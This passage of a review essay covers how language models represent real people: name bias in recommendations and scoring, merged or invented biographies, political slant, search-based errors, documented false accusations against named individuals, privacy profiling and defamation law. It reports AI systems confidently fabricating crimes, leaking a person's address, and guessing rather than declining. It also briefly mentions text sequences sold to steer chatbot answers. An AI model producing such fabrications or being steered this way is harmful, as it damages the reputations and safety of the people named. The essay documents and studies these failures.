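A search tool can bring in people whom a model would not name from its training alone. In a 2026 follow-up to *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Espín-Noboa and Méndez covered 22 models and included answers based on a web search. *Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) studied search-based answers about people outside academia, most of whom are not famous. Żatuchin works at Rankfor.AI, and his study is part of a series on which firms and people AI systems recommend.

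Żatuchin asked four models with web search 120 questions, such as "Who's the best real estate agent in Warsaw?", five times each. The questions covered estate agents, car salespeople and insurance brokers in Poland, Ireland, the Netherlands and the Baltic states. The models named an individual in 25.8% of answers and mostly named firms in the rest. The rate ranged from 9.3% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 38.0% for Grok 4.5, and from 9.1% for insurance brokers to 35.4% for estate agents. These rates are lower bounds, because the automatic name detector missed more than a third of the people in a check against known cases.

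The type of source seemed to matter more than the number of sources. Answers that named someone took 3.5% of their citations from individual professionals' websites, compared with 0.9% for other answers, and cited industry portals more often. This is a correlation, so it does not show that setting up a website would get a person named. Searches also confused places with the same name, so some answers to questions about Warsaw and Dublin used pages about businesses in Warsaw, Indiana, and Dublin, Ohio.

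Żatuchin also compiled a list of 939 professionals from LinkedIn. Only 26 of them appeared in any answer, and five people accounted for 58% of those appearances. A search tool can widen the pool of candidates, but answers may still concentrate on a few people. The study did not test whether the models already knew any of these professionals, so it cannot separate the influence of the search results from that of the models' memory.

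### Why associations do not reveal decisions

Asking a model what it associates with a name takes much less work than testing hundreds of decisions, but the answers can be a misleading guide to how it decides. In Abdullah X's study of Chilean surnames, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62.1 more high-status points than common ones when forced to divide 100 points between outcomes of differing status. In matched applications, however, its scores for the two groups were equivalent, within a margin of 0.10 standard deviations that the researcher had set in advance. Llama 4 Maverick had a far weaker association, at 7.0 points, but was the only model whose decisions showed a nominally significant advantage for elite surnames, and that advantage was small (0.095 standard deviations).

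Whether a model shows the association also depends on how the question is asked. When the models could answer that a surname was not enough information, four of the eight did so every time, although three of those four had shown a clear association when that answer was not available. Gemini 3.6 Flash inferred a status for every elite surname and for no other surnames.

The near-zero correlation between associations and decisions needs careful interpretation because almost all the effects on decisions were close to zero, which left little variation for the associations to explain. The applications also contained plenty of relevant evidence, so a surname added little. Strong associations might matter more when a model has only a few lines about someone, as in Wang and Song's sparse notes. These surnames also suggest a social class rather than the specific facts associated with a famous name.

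A preference can also exist inside a model without changing its final answer. Macharla Vasu and colleagues often found this when they compared each model's stated rating with its expected rating, which is the average of all possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. Elbouanani and colleagues' 2026 audit used a similar method with labels. For papers that the conference had accepted, Ministral 8B gave authors from stronger and weaker universities the same stated rating in 94.2% of comparisons, but its expected rating favoured the stronger university in 68.6% and the weaker one in 26.6%. The researchers call this a hidden bias, but the percentages don't show how large it is, because a lead of 0.01 points counts as much as a lead of one point.

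Such preferences matter most for papers near the acceptance threshold. QwQ 32B raised 21.4% of rejected papers above the threshold when they listed a stronger university, and 17.5% when they listed a weaker one. It lowered 3.2% of accepted papers below the threshold with a stronger university and 7.9% with a weaker one.

A model's explanation of its choice is also an unreliable guide to how much authority signals affected it. In Jinadu and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned authority in more of its justifications than Gemma 2 9B did (17.5% versus 11.0%), but swapping the authority signals changed Claude's recommendation less often (24.8% of cases versus 33.2%).

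## Generation: how false or slanted accounts of a person arise

A model writing freely can produce any claim about a person, including an accusation nobody has ever made, whereas a model assigning labels can only choose from the list it has. A harmful account can arise in five main ways: the model invents details about someone it barely knows, merges people who share a name, repeats a false source, gives someone the wrong role in real events, or presents true facts in a slanted tone.

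### Inventing details

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models about 3,991 well-known people, with prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". Teuken, a German model with only 7 billion weights, added the surname "Mijumbi" to the name of the Belgian footballer Romelu Lukaku and placed his birth in Kinshasa in 1989. Lukaku was born in Antwerp in 1993.

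This looks like a case of false familiarity, in which the model recognised the name but had no firm association with a date or place of birth. Kinshasa is a reasonable guess, because Lukaku's family comes from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Although Lukaku is famous, a small model can contain as little information about him as a large one does about a local solicitor.

### Merging people who share a name

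In the same study, the Chinese model Baichuan described Dmitry Pavlov, a Soviet general, as a physiologist "known primarily for his work with dogs", which is a description of Ivan Pavlov. The model seems to have given the facts it most strongly associates with the surname.

Giving a model source documents does not necessarily prevent false accounts. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia (4.6 on average). For each name, they retrieved five Wikipedia passages and told models to write a biography from those passages alone. Asked about Dick Hanley, Llama 2 13B wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. No such person existed, because the model had combined the correct birth date of a swimmer with the correct death date of a man in American football.

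A common measure of accuracy, FActScore, misses this error. It splits a text into short factual claims and calculates

FActScore = claims that Wikipedia supports / all claims

Chiang and Lee's stricter version first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person. It then checks each group against the page of the single person who fits it best. If six of ten claims come from the swimmer's page and four from the other man's, FActScore is 10/10 but the stricter score is 6/10. Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models:

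| Model | FActScore | Stricter score | People the text seems to describe | People whose facts it uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (early 2023) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each namesake. Llama wrote what looked like one biography but used facts about 1.7 people on average. The passages had titles such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", so the model had the information it needed to tell the namesakes apart. A Llama model five times larger did barely better. All these models are now very old, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. But checking claims one at a time can miss a false biography like these, because each claim may be true of someone with that name.

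### Repeating a false source

Suppose a news site reports that Petra Lindqvale, an invented councillor, resigned over missing funds, when the real reason was illness. A user asks a chatbot why she resigned, and it finds the article online and repeats the accusation. Jeripity Venkata found that newer models nearly always accept a single statement that contradicts their memory, which makes them especially likely to make this mistake.

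The same article could also have been in the model's pretraining data, particularly if other sites copied it. If the publisher later corrects the story, a new search may find the corrected version, but the correction does not change the model's weights.

### How a reporter, judge or victim becomes the offender

An account can also be false even when every source is accurate. Suppose Jonas Harkelby, an invented court reporter, has written 900 articles about trials. The model learns a strong link between "Jonas Harkelby" and words such as "fraud" and "sentenced". The link could be just as strong if he had been the defendant in those trials. Only the grammar and layout of the articles show whether he was the reporter or the defendant, and a byline is a weak clue because it is outside the sentences that describe the crime.

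When a user asks who Harkelby is, the model links his name to courts and crime, then has to generate a role for him. Crime articles contain much more about defendants than about the people who report on them, so "a convicted fraudster" may be the most likely continuation even though he is a reporter. The model's next sentences will tend to fit that description, so it may add a charge, a date and a prison term. Judges, witnesses and victims are at risk of being misdescribed for the same reason.

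This explanation fits the recall process that Ferrando and colleagues traced, but they tested attributes such as a player's birthplace, not a person's role in an event. A direct test would be to train models on invented articles in which reporters, victims and offenders appear near crime words equally often, then count how often they describe people in each role as the offender.

### How often models get people wrong

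OpenAI used an internal test called PersonQA, which asks questions about people based on publicly available facts. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) gives these results:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

The newer o3 gave more correct answers than o1 but hallucinated twice as often. OpenAI attributes both results to o3 making more claims overall, and the figures support this explanation. If both columns are shares of all the questions, o1 gave neither a correct nor a hallucinated answer to 37% of them, presumably because it often declined, compared with 8% for o3. But o3 was also less reliable when it did answer, getting about 36% of those questions wrong compared with about 25% for o1. As the software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted, OpenAI seems to have shared no further details of the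 test, so outsiders cannot check how hard the questions are or whom they concern.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later, reports results on the public FActScore questions, which ask for biographies of notable people. The model o3 listed the claims in each biography and checked them on the web. The charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* show the share of claims that were false:

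| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o | 5.6% | not given |

Web search reduced the error rate by a factor of about four for GPT-5 and o3, and about seven for o4-mini. These rates are not comparable with PersonQA's because they are percentages of claims, not of answers. Even with a low error rate per claim, many biographies can contain an error. If a biography makes 30 claims and errors occur independently, the chance of at least one false claim is about 68% without search (1 − (1 − 0.037)³⁰) and about 26% with it.

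Biographies of notable people are also an easy case. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of the thinking model's claims were false on prompts resembling real conversations on all subjects, over four times the rate for biographies. Nearly 5% of responses to these prompts contained a major error. These figures are approximate because the automatic grader agreed with human checkers on only 75% of claims.

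Several newer generations of models have appeared since, and a test from 2026 suggests that the willingness to guess has not disappeared. AA-Omniscience has 6,000 expert-level questions on subjects such as law and health, but not specifically on people. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* (2026) explains that its hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly wrong answers + abstentions)

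The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports that when GPT-5.5 did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one 86% of the time, compared with 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 also had the highest accuracy, at 57%, so it was wrong on about 37% of all the questions. A model that rarely declines to answer is a particular risk to people it has learned little about, since it will often lack the correct answer to questions about them.

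None of these tests distinguishes a wrong birthplace from a false accusation of fraud. A model could therefore improve its score without becoming less likely to make the most harmful errors.

### Slanted accounts of political figures

A biography can also mislead without making false claims. Suppose a mayor closed two libraries and balanced the budget. One model might write that the mayor "rescued the town's finances" and mention the libraries in passing, while another might open with "closed two libraries to cut costs". The accounts differ in which facts they include, their order and their wording, and a fact-checker would not mark these differences as errors.

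Buyl and colleagues designed their study to measure how favourably models describe people. They used the six official languages of the United Nations, although not every model supports all six, which gave 77 combinations of model and language. The study had two stages:

1. They asked the model to tell them about the person, with no mention of politics or morality.
2. They started a new conversation with the same model, showed it the description as something "someone" had written, and asked what the writer probably thought of the person. The model chose from five options between "very negative" and "very positive", which the researchers converted to scores from 0 to 1.

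The researchers collected 307,307 pairs of responses. They discarded 14.26% because the description did not match the person's Wikipedia summary or the model had refused to give one. After further checks, 257,417 pairs remained. GPT-4 had also tagged each person with political attributes from a set of 61, such as "Peace" or "European Union: negative". For each model and language, the researchers averaged the scores of the people with each tag.

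These averages varied most along a dimension from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which accounted for 54.7% of the variation. Models prompted in English, French or Spanish were nearer the progressive end than models prompted in Arabic, Chinese or Russian. Models from Western countries were relatively favourable to people with tags such as human rights and equality, and Russian models to people with pro-Russian tags.

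Differences in prompt language and model origin tended to reinforce each other. American models prompted in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured people with progressive tags, and xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were closer to Grok than to Gemini, so the results do not match an obvious ranking of the companies' politics.

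The main objection is that each model graded its own description. A harsh score could mean that the description was harsh or that the model graded a balanced one harshly. The second is realistic because the studies of sentiment labels found that a politician's name can change how a model classifies the same sentence. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that their score combines both effects. Having every model grade every other model's descriptions would separate them. If Gemini's texts scored higher whichever model graded them, the slant would be in the texts themselves.

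The scores also do not separate slant from factual error. The check against Wikipedia tested only whether the two texts "vaguely" described the same person, and it allowed wrong dates and places. An invented achievement could therefore produce a favourable score.

It is also unclear how much the developer's country explains. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), which tested one model from nearly every developer, treats origin only as a correlate, because origin varies with model family, size and training method. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes either. The evidence for an effect of language is stronger, because researchers can test the same model in several languages. *Clash of Languages* (2026) also found that models' political neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt, but it asked about topics such as nationalism, not about people.

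Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two surveys of moral and social values to ten Chinese and ten American models. All 20 responded more like American people than like Chinese people, and prompting in Chinese made little difference. This does not necessarily contradict the finding about origin, because Buyl and colleagues compared models only with one another. Chinese models could be less American in outlook than American models and still be closer to the American public than to the Chinese public.

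The practical size of the slant is uncertain. In *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, Dolan (2026) reports that one of the researchers, Tijl De Bie, told PsyPost the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation" but could add up because so many people use the models. The 19 models date from 2023 and 2024, so the study is better evidence that such differences can exist than of how any current product behaves.

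### What web search changes

When a chatbot searches the web before answering, its account of a person depends on both the pages it retrieves and what the model learned in training. The GPT-5 figures suggest that searching prevents many invented claims about notable people. Searching can also introduce errors. *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems* (2026) warns that outdated or irrelevant pages can mislead a model, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of search-based systems, cites error rates of up to 33% for legal research tools that retrieve documents. Pages may also cover the right subject but lack the fact the user wants, or contradict one another.

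Errors can also build up over several searches. If the model makes a false assumption about a person after the first search, it may use that assumption to write the next query, which finds pages that seem to confirm it. *SearchAuditor* (2026) describes a case in which the model Kimi K2.6 had to identify someone from a few biographical clues, including a degree in economics. One search returned an irrelevant snippet from a crossword-solving site about the surname of someone from South Sudan. This led the model to search for a "South Sudanese economist", and it gave the surname of the one it found as its answer.

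A model can make a similar mistake by attributing one person's criminal record to another person with the same name. The test in *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) sets a sensible standard. If several people fit the user's description, the model should ask which one the user means. A correct guess still counts as a failure to notice the ambiguity.

### Telling errors of memory from errors of retrieval

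A false claim in a search-based answer may come from a web page, from the model's memory or from a combination of the two. For example, a page might correctly report that Jonas Harkelby attended a fraud trial, and the model might wrongly add from memory that he was the defendant. The person the claim is about usually sees only the final answer and a few links. A link beside the claim does not establish its source, because the linked page may not support the claim and the model may have read other pages that it did not cite.

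The most useful evidence is a complete log of the searches and the text that the model received. An investigator can compare this with what the same model writes when search is off:

| | Model also makes the claim without search | Model does not make it without search |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is in the retrieved text | Either source could be responsible | Probably retrieval |
| Claim is not in the retrieved text | Probably memory | Probably joining or misreading, or a chance invention |

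Two further experiments can help with the unclear cases. When the claim is in both places, the investigator can remove it from the retrieved text and run the prompt again. If the model still makes the claim, its memory is enough to produce it. When the claim is in neither place, the investigator can replace the person's name with an invented one throughout the prompt and pages. If the claim then disappears, the model's associations with the real name probably contributed to it, but if it remains, the model more likely misread the pages. Each version needs many runs because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

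Developers can also test a whole system for this problem by asking questions whose answers are known to be absent from the documents. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses this method and counts any answer to such a question as a "grounding violation", even if it is true. Most of these violations come from the model's memory. The method measures how often a system goes beyond its documents, but it can't identify the source of a particular claim about a person.

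Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for more direct evidence. *InterpDetect* (2025) builds on a method that separately scores the contributions of retrieved text and stored knowledge. Earlier work found that errors often occur when the later feed-forward components add too much stored knowledge and the attention heads give too little weight to the retrieved text. Outsiders can apply this method to open-weight models, but not to a commercial chatbot whose weights are secret. They can still rerun their own prompts with search on and off if the product allows it, but by then the company may have updated the model and the web pages may have changed.

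## Harms to the people named

A model's false or slanted output can damage the reputation and privacy of the person it names, reduce their opportunities and visibility, and force them to spend time getting it corrected. Some people have documented such harms happening to them, but other harms are only inferred from experiments on models.

| Loss | Best available evidence |
|---|---|
| Reputation | Documented false statements; their effect on readers is mostly an inference |
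| Opportunities | One documented cancellation; experiments on scores |
| Visibility | Experiments on lists; the cost to those left out is an inference |
| Privacy | A documented case and an experiment |
| Time and money spent on correction | Documented cases |

### Reputation

In 2024 Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who had covered trials in Tübingen for decades, typed his name and town into Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to see how it presented his articles. Copilot described him as a child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on widows. According to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, these descriptions all matched defendants in cases he had covered.

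Bernklau then entered the name of a criminal judge he knew. Copilot named the judge as the perpetrator in an abuse case he had decided a few weeks earlier, according to The Register's *Microsoft Bing Copilot accuses reporter of crimes he covered* (2024). This second error makes a coincidence less likely. The usual explanation, given in Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), is that the model had learned to link Bernklau's name with crime from his articles. The judge's case is harder to explain this way, because the ruling was probably too recent to be in the training data. Copilot probably found it by searching and then confused the roles. Copilot also listed web sources for its claims about Bernklau, but The Decoder found that most had nothing to do with him.

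In a similar reversal, ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood had pleaded guilty to bribery and gone to prison (Sands, 2023, *Can a 'bot' be held accountable for defamatory statements?*). Hood was connected with a real foreign bribery scandal involving a subsidiary of Australia's central bank, but he had helped expose it. He later became mayor of Hepburn Shire, near Melbourne.

The false story about Marsha Blackburn, a US senator from Tennessee, seems to be entirely made up. In 2025 someone asked Google's model Gemma, "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?" It produced a detailed account of an accusation during a 1987 campaign. Blackburn replied that there had never been such an accusation and that the campaign took place in 1998 (Dataconomy, 2025). She also said that Gemma had supplied links to fake news articles (Fortune, 2025). The question introduced the accusation, so the answer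 does not show that Gemma had learned to associate her with this crime. Asking the same question about other senators would help show whether it had.

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, encountered hostility from chatbots more than false facts. In 2023 he wrote about a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney. In a later column, excerpted by Longreads, he writes that readers spent months sending him chatbot answers that seemed hostile to him. When asked how it felt about him, a version of Meta's Llama 3, released more than a year after the Sydney story, responded with a rant ending "I hate Kevin Roose."

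Roose thinks the models learned to associate his name with the downfall of a prominent chatbot and so treated him as a threat. Bjarnason, a web developer and critic of the technology, finds it more plausible that many people online wrote unkindly about Roose and the model imitated them. Both explanations involve an association learned from public text, and nobody has traced the training data to determine which is right. One rant is weak evidence of a stable association, especially since the question invited an emotional answer, although the readers' screenshots make the evidence somewhat stronger.

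These cases show what the systems wrote but give little evidence of how many people believed it. Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023) reports that members of the public told Hood about the false claim, so other people had at least read it. Bernklau himself found the claims about him.

### Opportunities

In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community in Nova Scotia, cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac because of false information about him. Google's AI Overview, the generated summary that can appear above search results, had included false claims that he had convictions for sexual assault and other offences and was on the national sex offender registry. Mixmag's *Canadian artist's gig cancelled after AI wrongly identifies him* quotes the chief's message, which gave MacIsaac's "past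 criminal convictions" as the reason for the cancellation, although he had no convictions.

MacIsaac later learned that the claims came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name, according to The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025). Google apologised to him, as did the First Nation, which said the cancellation had harmed his reputation and livelihood. The case is strong evidence that a false account can cause someone to lose work, but weaker evidence about learned associations, because the summary seems to have merged information about two people from web pages.

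MacIsaac could trace his loss because the chief told him the reason. A distorted score is much harder to discover. Suppose an employer interviews every applicant whom its model scores at 6.8 or more out of 10, and the model gives one applicant 6.7 where the same application under another name would have received 7.0. The applicant receives an ordinary rejection and sees neither the prompt nor the score. The employer sees the score, but 6.7 looks reasonable and there is no reference work to check it against, whereas anyone who knows Hood's history can recognise a false statement about him.

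Even an applicant who suspected this could not easily test for it. They would need to swap names in the employer's exact prompt, using the same settings and model version, and repeat the test many times because scores vary from run to run. If repeated scores had a standard deviation of one point, reliably detecting a difference of 0.3 points would take about 175 runs with each name. The employer or the developer could run this test at little cost.

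No case discussed here documents a person losing a job or a publication because of what a model associated with their name. Experiments have found that names can shift scores, and the lost jobs are inferred from those results. Such losses are hard to detect, so the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that they are rare.

### Visibility

People can also be harmed when a model doesn't mention them. In the experiments on recommendations, models left out most important papers and nearly all the listed professionals. If users choose from the models' recommendations, the people left out probably lose clients, invitations or citations. But nobody has measured that loss, and some of those people would have been just as hard to find through an ordinary search engine or a colleague's suggestions.

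Attempts to fix false claims about someone can also make that person less visible. After months of complaints, Bernklau told The Register that Copilot seemed to have blocked his name completely. Such a block stops the accusations but also hides decades of legitimate work. Nieman Lab reports that by September 2024 Microsoft had replaced the block with a prepared answer about the accusations, which explained that he was not guilty of any of them. This is fairer to him, but anyone who asks about him still learns that a chatbot once called him a criminal.

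### Privacy

Unlike harm to reputation, harm to privacy can come from a true statement. Copilot gave out Bernklau's full address and telephone number and offered directions to his home. It also falsely claimed that he had abused children, so the accurate contact details could have put him in physical danger.

It is unclear whether Copilot had learned these details in training or found them in a search. Researchers have tested both possibilities. Staufer's tests showed that even a small model can hold facts such as the occupation or birthplace of lesser-known people. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what a stranger can learn about someone from public pages. Starting from little more than a name and affiliation, their system used automated search and reasoning to build a detailed profile in under 10 minutes for less than $3. Over 90% of the facts in these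 profiles were correct.

Chen and colleagues divide the exposed information into three levels. The first and most obvious is what a page states outright, such as an email address. The second is what a model can infer from a single text, such as the writer's city from a remark about local traffic rules. The third is what a model can infer by combining sources that reveal little by themselves. In one of their examples, a student posts an acceptance email from a conference with the name hidden and mentions good food near campus in another post. These posts identify the student when combined with the student's city, which the platform displays and which has only one university, and the conference's public list of accepted papers and their authors.

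For most private individuals, this route probably threatens privacy more than a model's memory does, because it works on people the model has never learned anything about. Removing information about a person from the model's weights would therefore leave much of the risk in place.

### Time and money spent on correction

Bernklau's attempts to correct the record are the best documented. Prosecutors twice refused to bring charges. According to heise online, they rejected his complaint because no real person could be considered the author of the statements. The Bavarian data protection office contacted Microsoft, and the claims disappeared. According to a German television report transcribed by the video company alugha, they returned after three days. Bernklau then hired a lawyer. *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* (Ibrahim, 2026) reported in May 2026 that his legal action had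 initially failed.

Hood threatened to sue OpenAI but dropped the case. He told The Courier that it would have cost tens of thousands of dollars and that suing was "pretty prohibitive for the average person". MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in February 2026 but ended the case on July 29, according to *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Powless, 2026). Neither case produced a ruling. Complaining to the company does not reliably end the problem either. James Keene, an American author, is still suing Google. His complaint, described in Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), alleges that Google's AI Overviews were still making false claims about him in late September 2026, long after he had reported them.

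Roose tried to change the models' answers. Bhargava, a marketing commentator, writes that Roose consulted two experts in a new trade that tries to influence what chatbots write. One of them used a "strategic text sequence", a string of characters designed to steer a model's answer, and Bhargava reports that the response changed completely. Such text works when the model reads it but removes nothing from the weights, so another product could still produce the old answers. Harrison Dupré, in *Shady Firms Say They're Already Manipulating Chatbots to Say Nice Things*, describes a growing industry selling these services. People who can pay may therefore get kinder descriptions, whether or not they deserve them.

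### Public figures and private individuals

Models have learned a great deal about public figures, so the main risk to public figures is that their reputation will affect tasks where it is irrelevant. The clearest example is the politicians whose names changed sentiment labels, though that evidence comes from experiments. A damaged reputation may also harm public figures more than private individuals. Hood's lawyer told Fortune (2023) that for an elected official reputation is "central to his role".

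Less is written about private individuals, so a model is more likely to invent claims about them or confuse them with someone of the same name. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT about himself and received a false story that he had killed two of his children. A reader who knows nothing else about such a person has no reason to doubt the answer, whereas a false claim about a senator contradicts thousands of news articles.

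The two groups also differ in their power to reply. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, within days of Senator Marsha Blackburn's letter to its chief executive. Three weeks later, her office still complained in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025) that the company had not responded meaningfully. Bernklau spent three months getting unstable results, and went public only as a last resort because he feared spreading the slander further. Someone without media contacts might not have had that option.

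This division is rough. MacIsaac is an award-winning musician, yet a summary confused him with someone else. Bernklau, like lawyers and judges, falls in between, because his name appears often in print but little of the text is about him.

The known cases are also a poor guide to how often each group is harmed, because they come from people who found the false claim and could interest a journalist, regulator or court in it. A private individual who lost a tenancy because of a chatbot's answer might never find out why.

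### One model behind many decisions

Many companies build products on the same few models, so one bad association can affect a person in several places. Suppose five employers each have a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a suitable applicant. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject the applicant is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If all five use the same model in the same way and it makes the same error each time, the chance rises to 20%, even though the average number of wrongful rejections is still one.

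Real products will fall between these extremes. Employers write different prompts, and Fouilhé and colleagues found that rewording a prompt can greatly change how much a model relies on its memory. No study discussed here follows the same named people through several employers' systems, so the claim that different employers' systems would repeatedly reject the same person is still an inference.

A faulty model can remain available after a company removes it from one product. When Google took Gemma out of AI Studio, developers could still use it through an API, according to Outlook Business. Gemma is also an open-weight model, so Google could not withdraw the copies that people had already downloaded. Roose's experience suggests that models from different companies can share an association, since Meta's model had no connection with Microsoft's. This is probably because developers train on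 much of the same public text.

### When a false output becomes a source

A chatbot's false claim can also end up on a web page, where another system may find it. In 2023 ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment scandal about Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, and supplied fake citations to news reports. Clayton Utz's *It's not a lie, says generative AI* recounts that after Turley wrote an article about the false accusation, Bing repeated the accusation and cited his article as proof. Bernklau's fear of publicity was reasonable, because a public denial has to put the name and the accusation on the same page.

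Websites also publish invented material without labelling it. In June 2026 Techdirt carried a post by Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, about a supposed news site that had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts in two months. A language model could later attribute the invented quotations to a real person with one of those names.

Developers could also include such pages in the training data for their next models, which would turn one system's error into another's learned association. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist quoted in The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (2024), warned that text a model memorises is "memorialized" in it. Such a transfer between models is plausible, but the Turley case documents only the step from a published article to a search-based answer, and nobody in these cases traced a false claim from one model's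 output into another model's weights.

### How much the small effects matter

The measured effects on scores and labels may be too small to worry about. In the tests by Wang and Song and by Abdullah X, names made little or no difference to some current models' decisions. Human judges also favour known names, so an unknown author may be better off if a model replaces a more biased reviewer.

A model's associations may not harm every person named. The harm should be judged against the process that the model replaces, but few studies have made that comparison. However, a small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people. A biased human reviewer also affects only the work they review, while a company can apply one model to millions of people.

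The argument is mostly irrelevant to false accusations. MacIsaac lost a concert because of a single summary, and correct descriptions of nearly every other musician would not have helped him. Most documented cases involve systems from 2023 to 2025, and newer systems probably make fewer false accusations. But with more than a billion people using AI, even a very low error rate could produce many of them.

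## Liability for defamation

Defamation law deals with false statements that damage someone's reputation. It developed around human speakers and publishers, who normally know what they are publishing. A company that runs a chatbot does not read an answer before the user does, and may never find out that the chatbot has called someone a criminal. This makes some of the law hard to apply, especially the rules about fault.

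US courts have issued few rulings on liability for defamation by chatbots. As of October 2025, no US court had awarded damages over a chatbot's statements, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. The two main rulings since then only allowed claims to continue.

### The elements of a claim

The details differ between states, but a claimant generally has to prove four things: a false statement of fact about them, publication to someone else, fault, and harm.

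Falsity is usually the easiest element to prove, because court records can show that the claimant was never convicted of a crime. It is harder to settle whether a reasonable reader would take the output as a statement of fact, since a chatbot's answer may read like an encyclopedia entry but appear with a warning that it could be wrong. The statement must also be about the claimant, which can be uncertain if several people share the name.

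A statement counts as published once one person other than the claimant has read it. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, a law firm's overview, notes that an answer to a single user may be enough if the law treats the company as the speaker. But a person who asks a chatbot about themselves and finds an accusation, as Martin Bernklau did, has not yet shown that anyone else read it. The number of readers also affects the harm. If 5,000 people ask about someone and 2% of the answers contain a false accusation, about 100 people will see one. A claimant might be able to find the number of readers from the company's logs, but can rarely get them before suing.

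The standard for fault depends on who the claimant is. A private individual usually has to prove negligence, which means that the publisher failed to take reasonable care. A public figure has to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. Actual malice means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was, not that the publisher felt ill will. The US Supreme Court set this rule in 1964 to protect public debate. Some people are so famous that they are public figures for all purposes, while others are public figures only on a subject they have chosen to debate in public.

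A public figure who sues a company for defamation must show actual malice in the people responsible for the publication. A model's learned association with a name does not count as knowledge under this test, so the court has to ask what employees knew. The people models have learned most about are usually public figures, so they face the hardest legal test. Private individuals face an easier one but may have less money to sue.

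Harm can include lost work, a damaged reputation or distress. Under a rule called defamation per se, some states presume harm when the statement accuses someone of something as serious as a crime. Others, including Tennessee, require evidence of harm.

| Case | Claimant | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI (Georgia) | A person, a radio host | OpenAI won without a trial in May 2025 |
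| Battle v. Microsoft (Maryland) | A person, an aerospace educator | Sent to arbitration in October 2024 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | A person, a political activist | Settled in August 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google (Delaware) | The same activist | Allowed to proceed in July 2026; no later ruling reported |
| Keene v. Google (Illinois) | A person, an author | Partly allowed in September 2026; complaint amended in October |
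| LTL LED v. Google (Minnesota) | A company, Wolf River Electric | Returned to state court in January 2026; no ruling on liability reported |

### Walters v. OpenAI

Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) recounts how Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun news site, used ChatGPT in May 2023 to research a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, against the attorney general of Washington State. Riehl pasted in parts of the foundation's complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then gave it a link to the complaint, and ChatGPT replied that it could not open links. When he tried again, it produced a summary in which Mark Walters was the foundation's treasurer and was accused of embezzling its money.

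Walters was a radio host, and the lawsuit did not involve embezzlement. But Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* points out that he was also a media spokesperson for the foundation. A learned association between his name and the foundation's may have led ChatGPT to name him, though nobody seems to have tested this.

On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, a decision made without a trial when the evidence leaves no factual dispute that could change the result. She gave three independent reasons.

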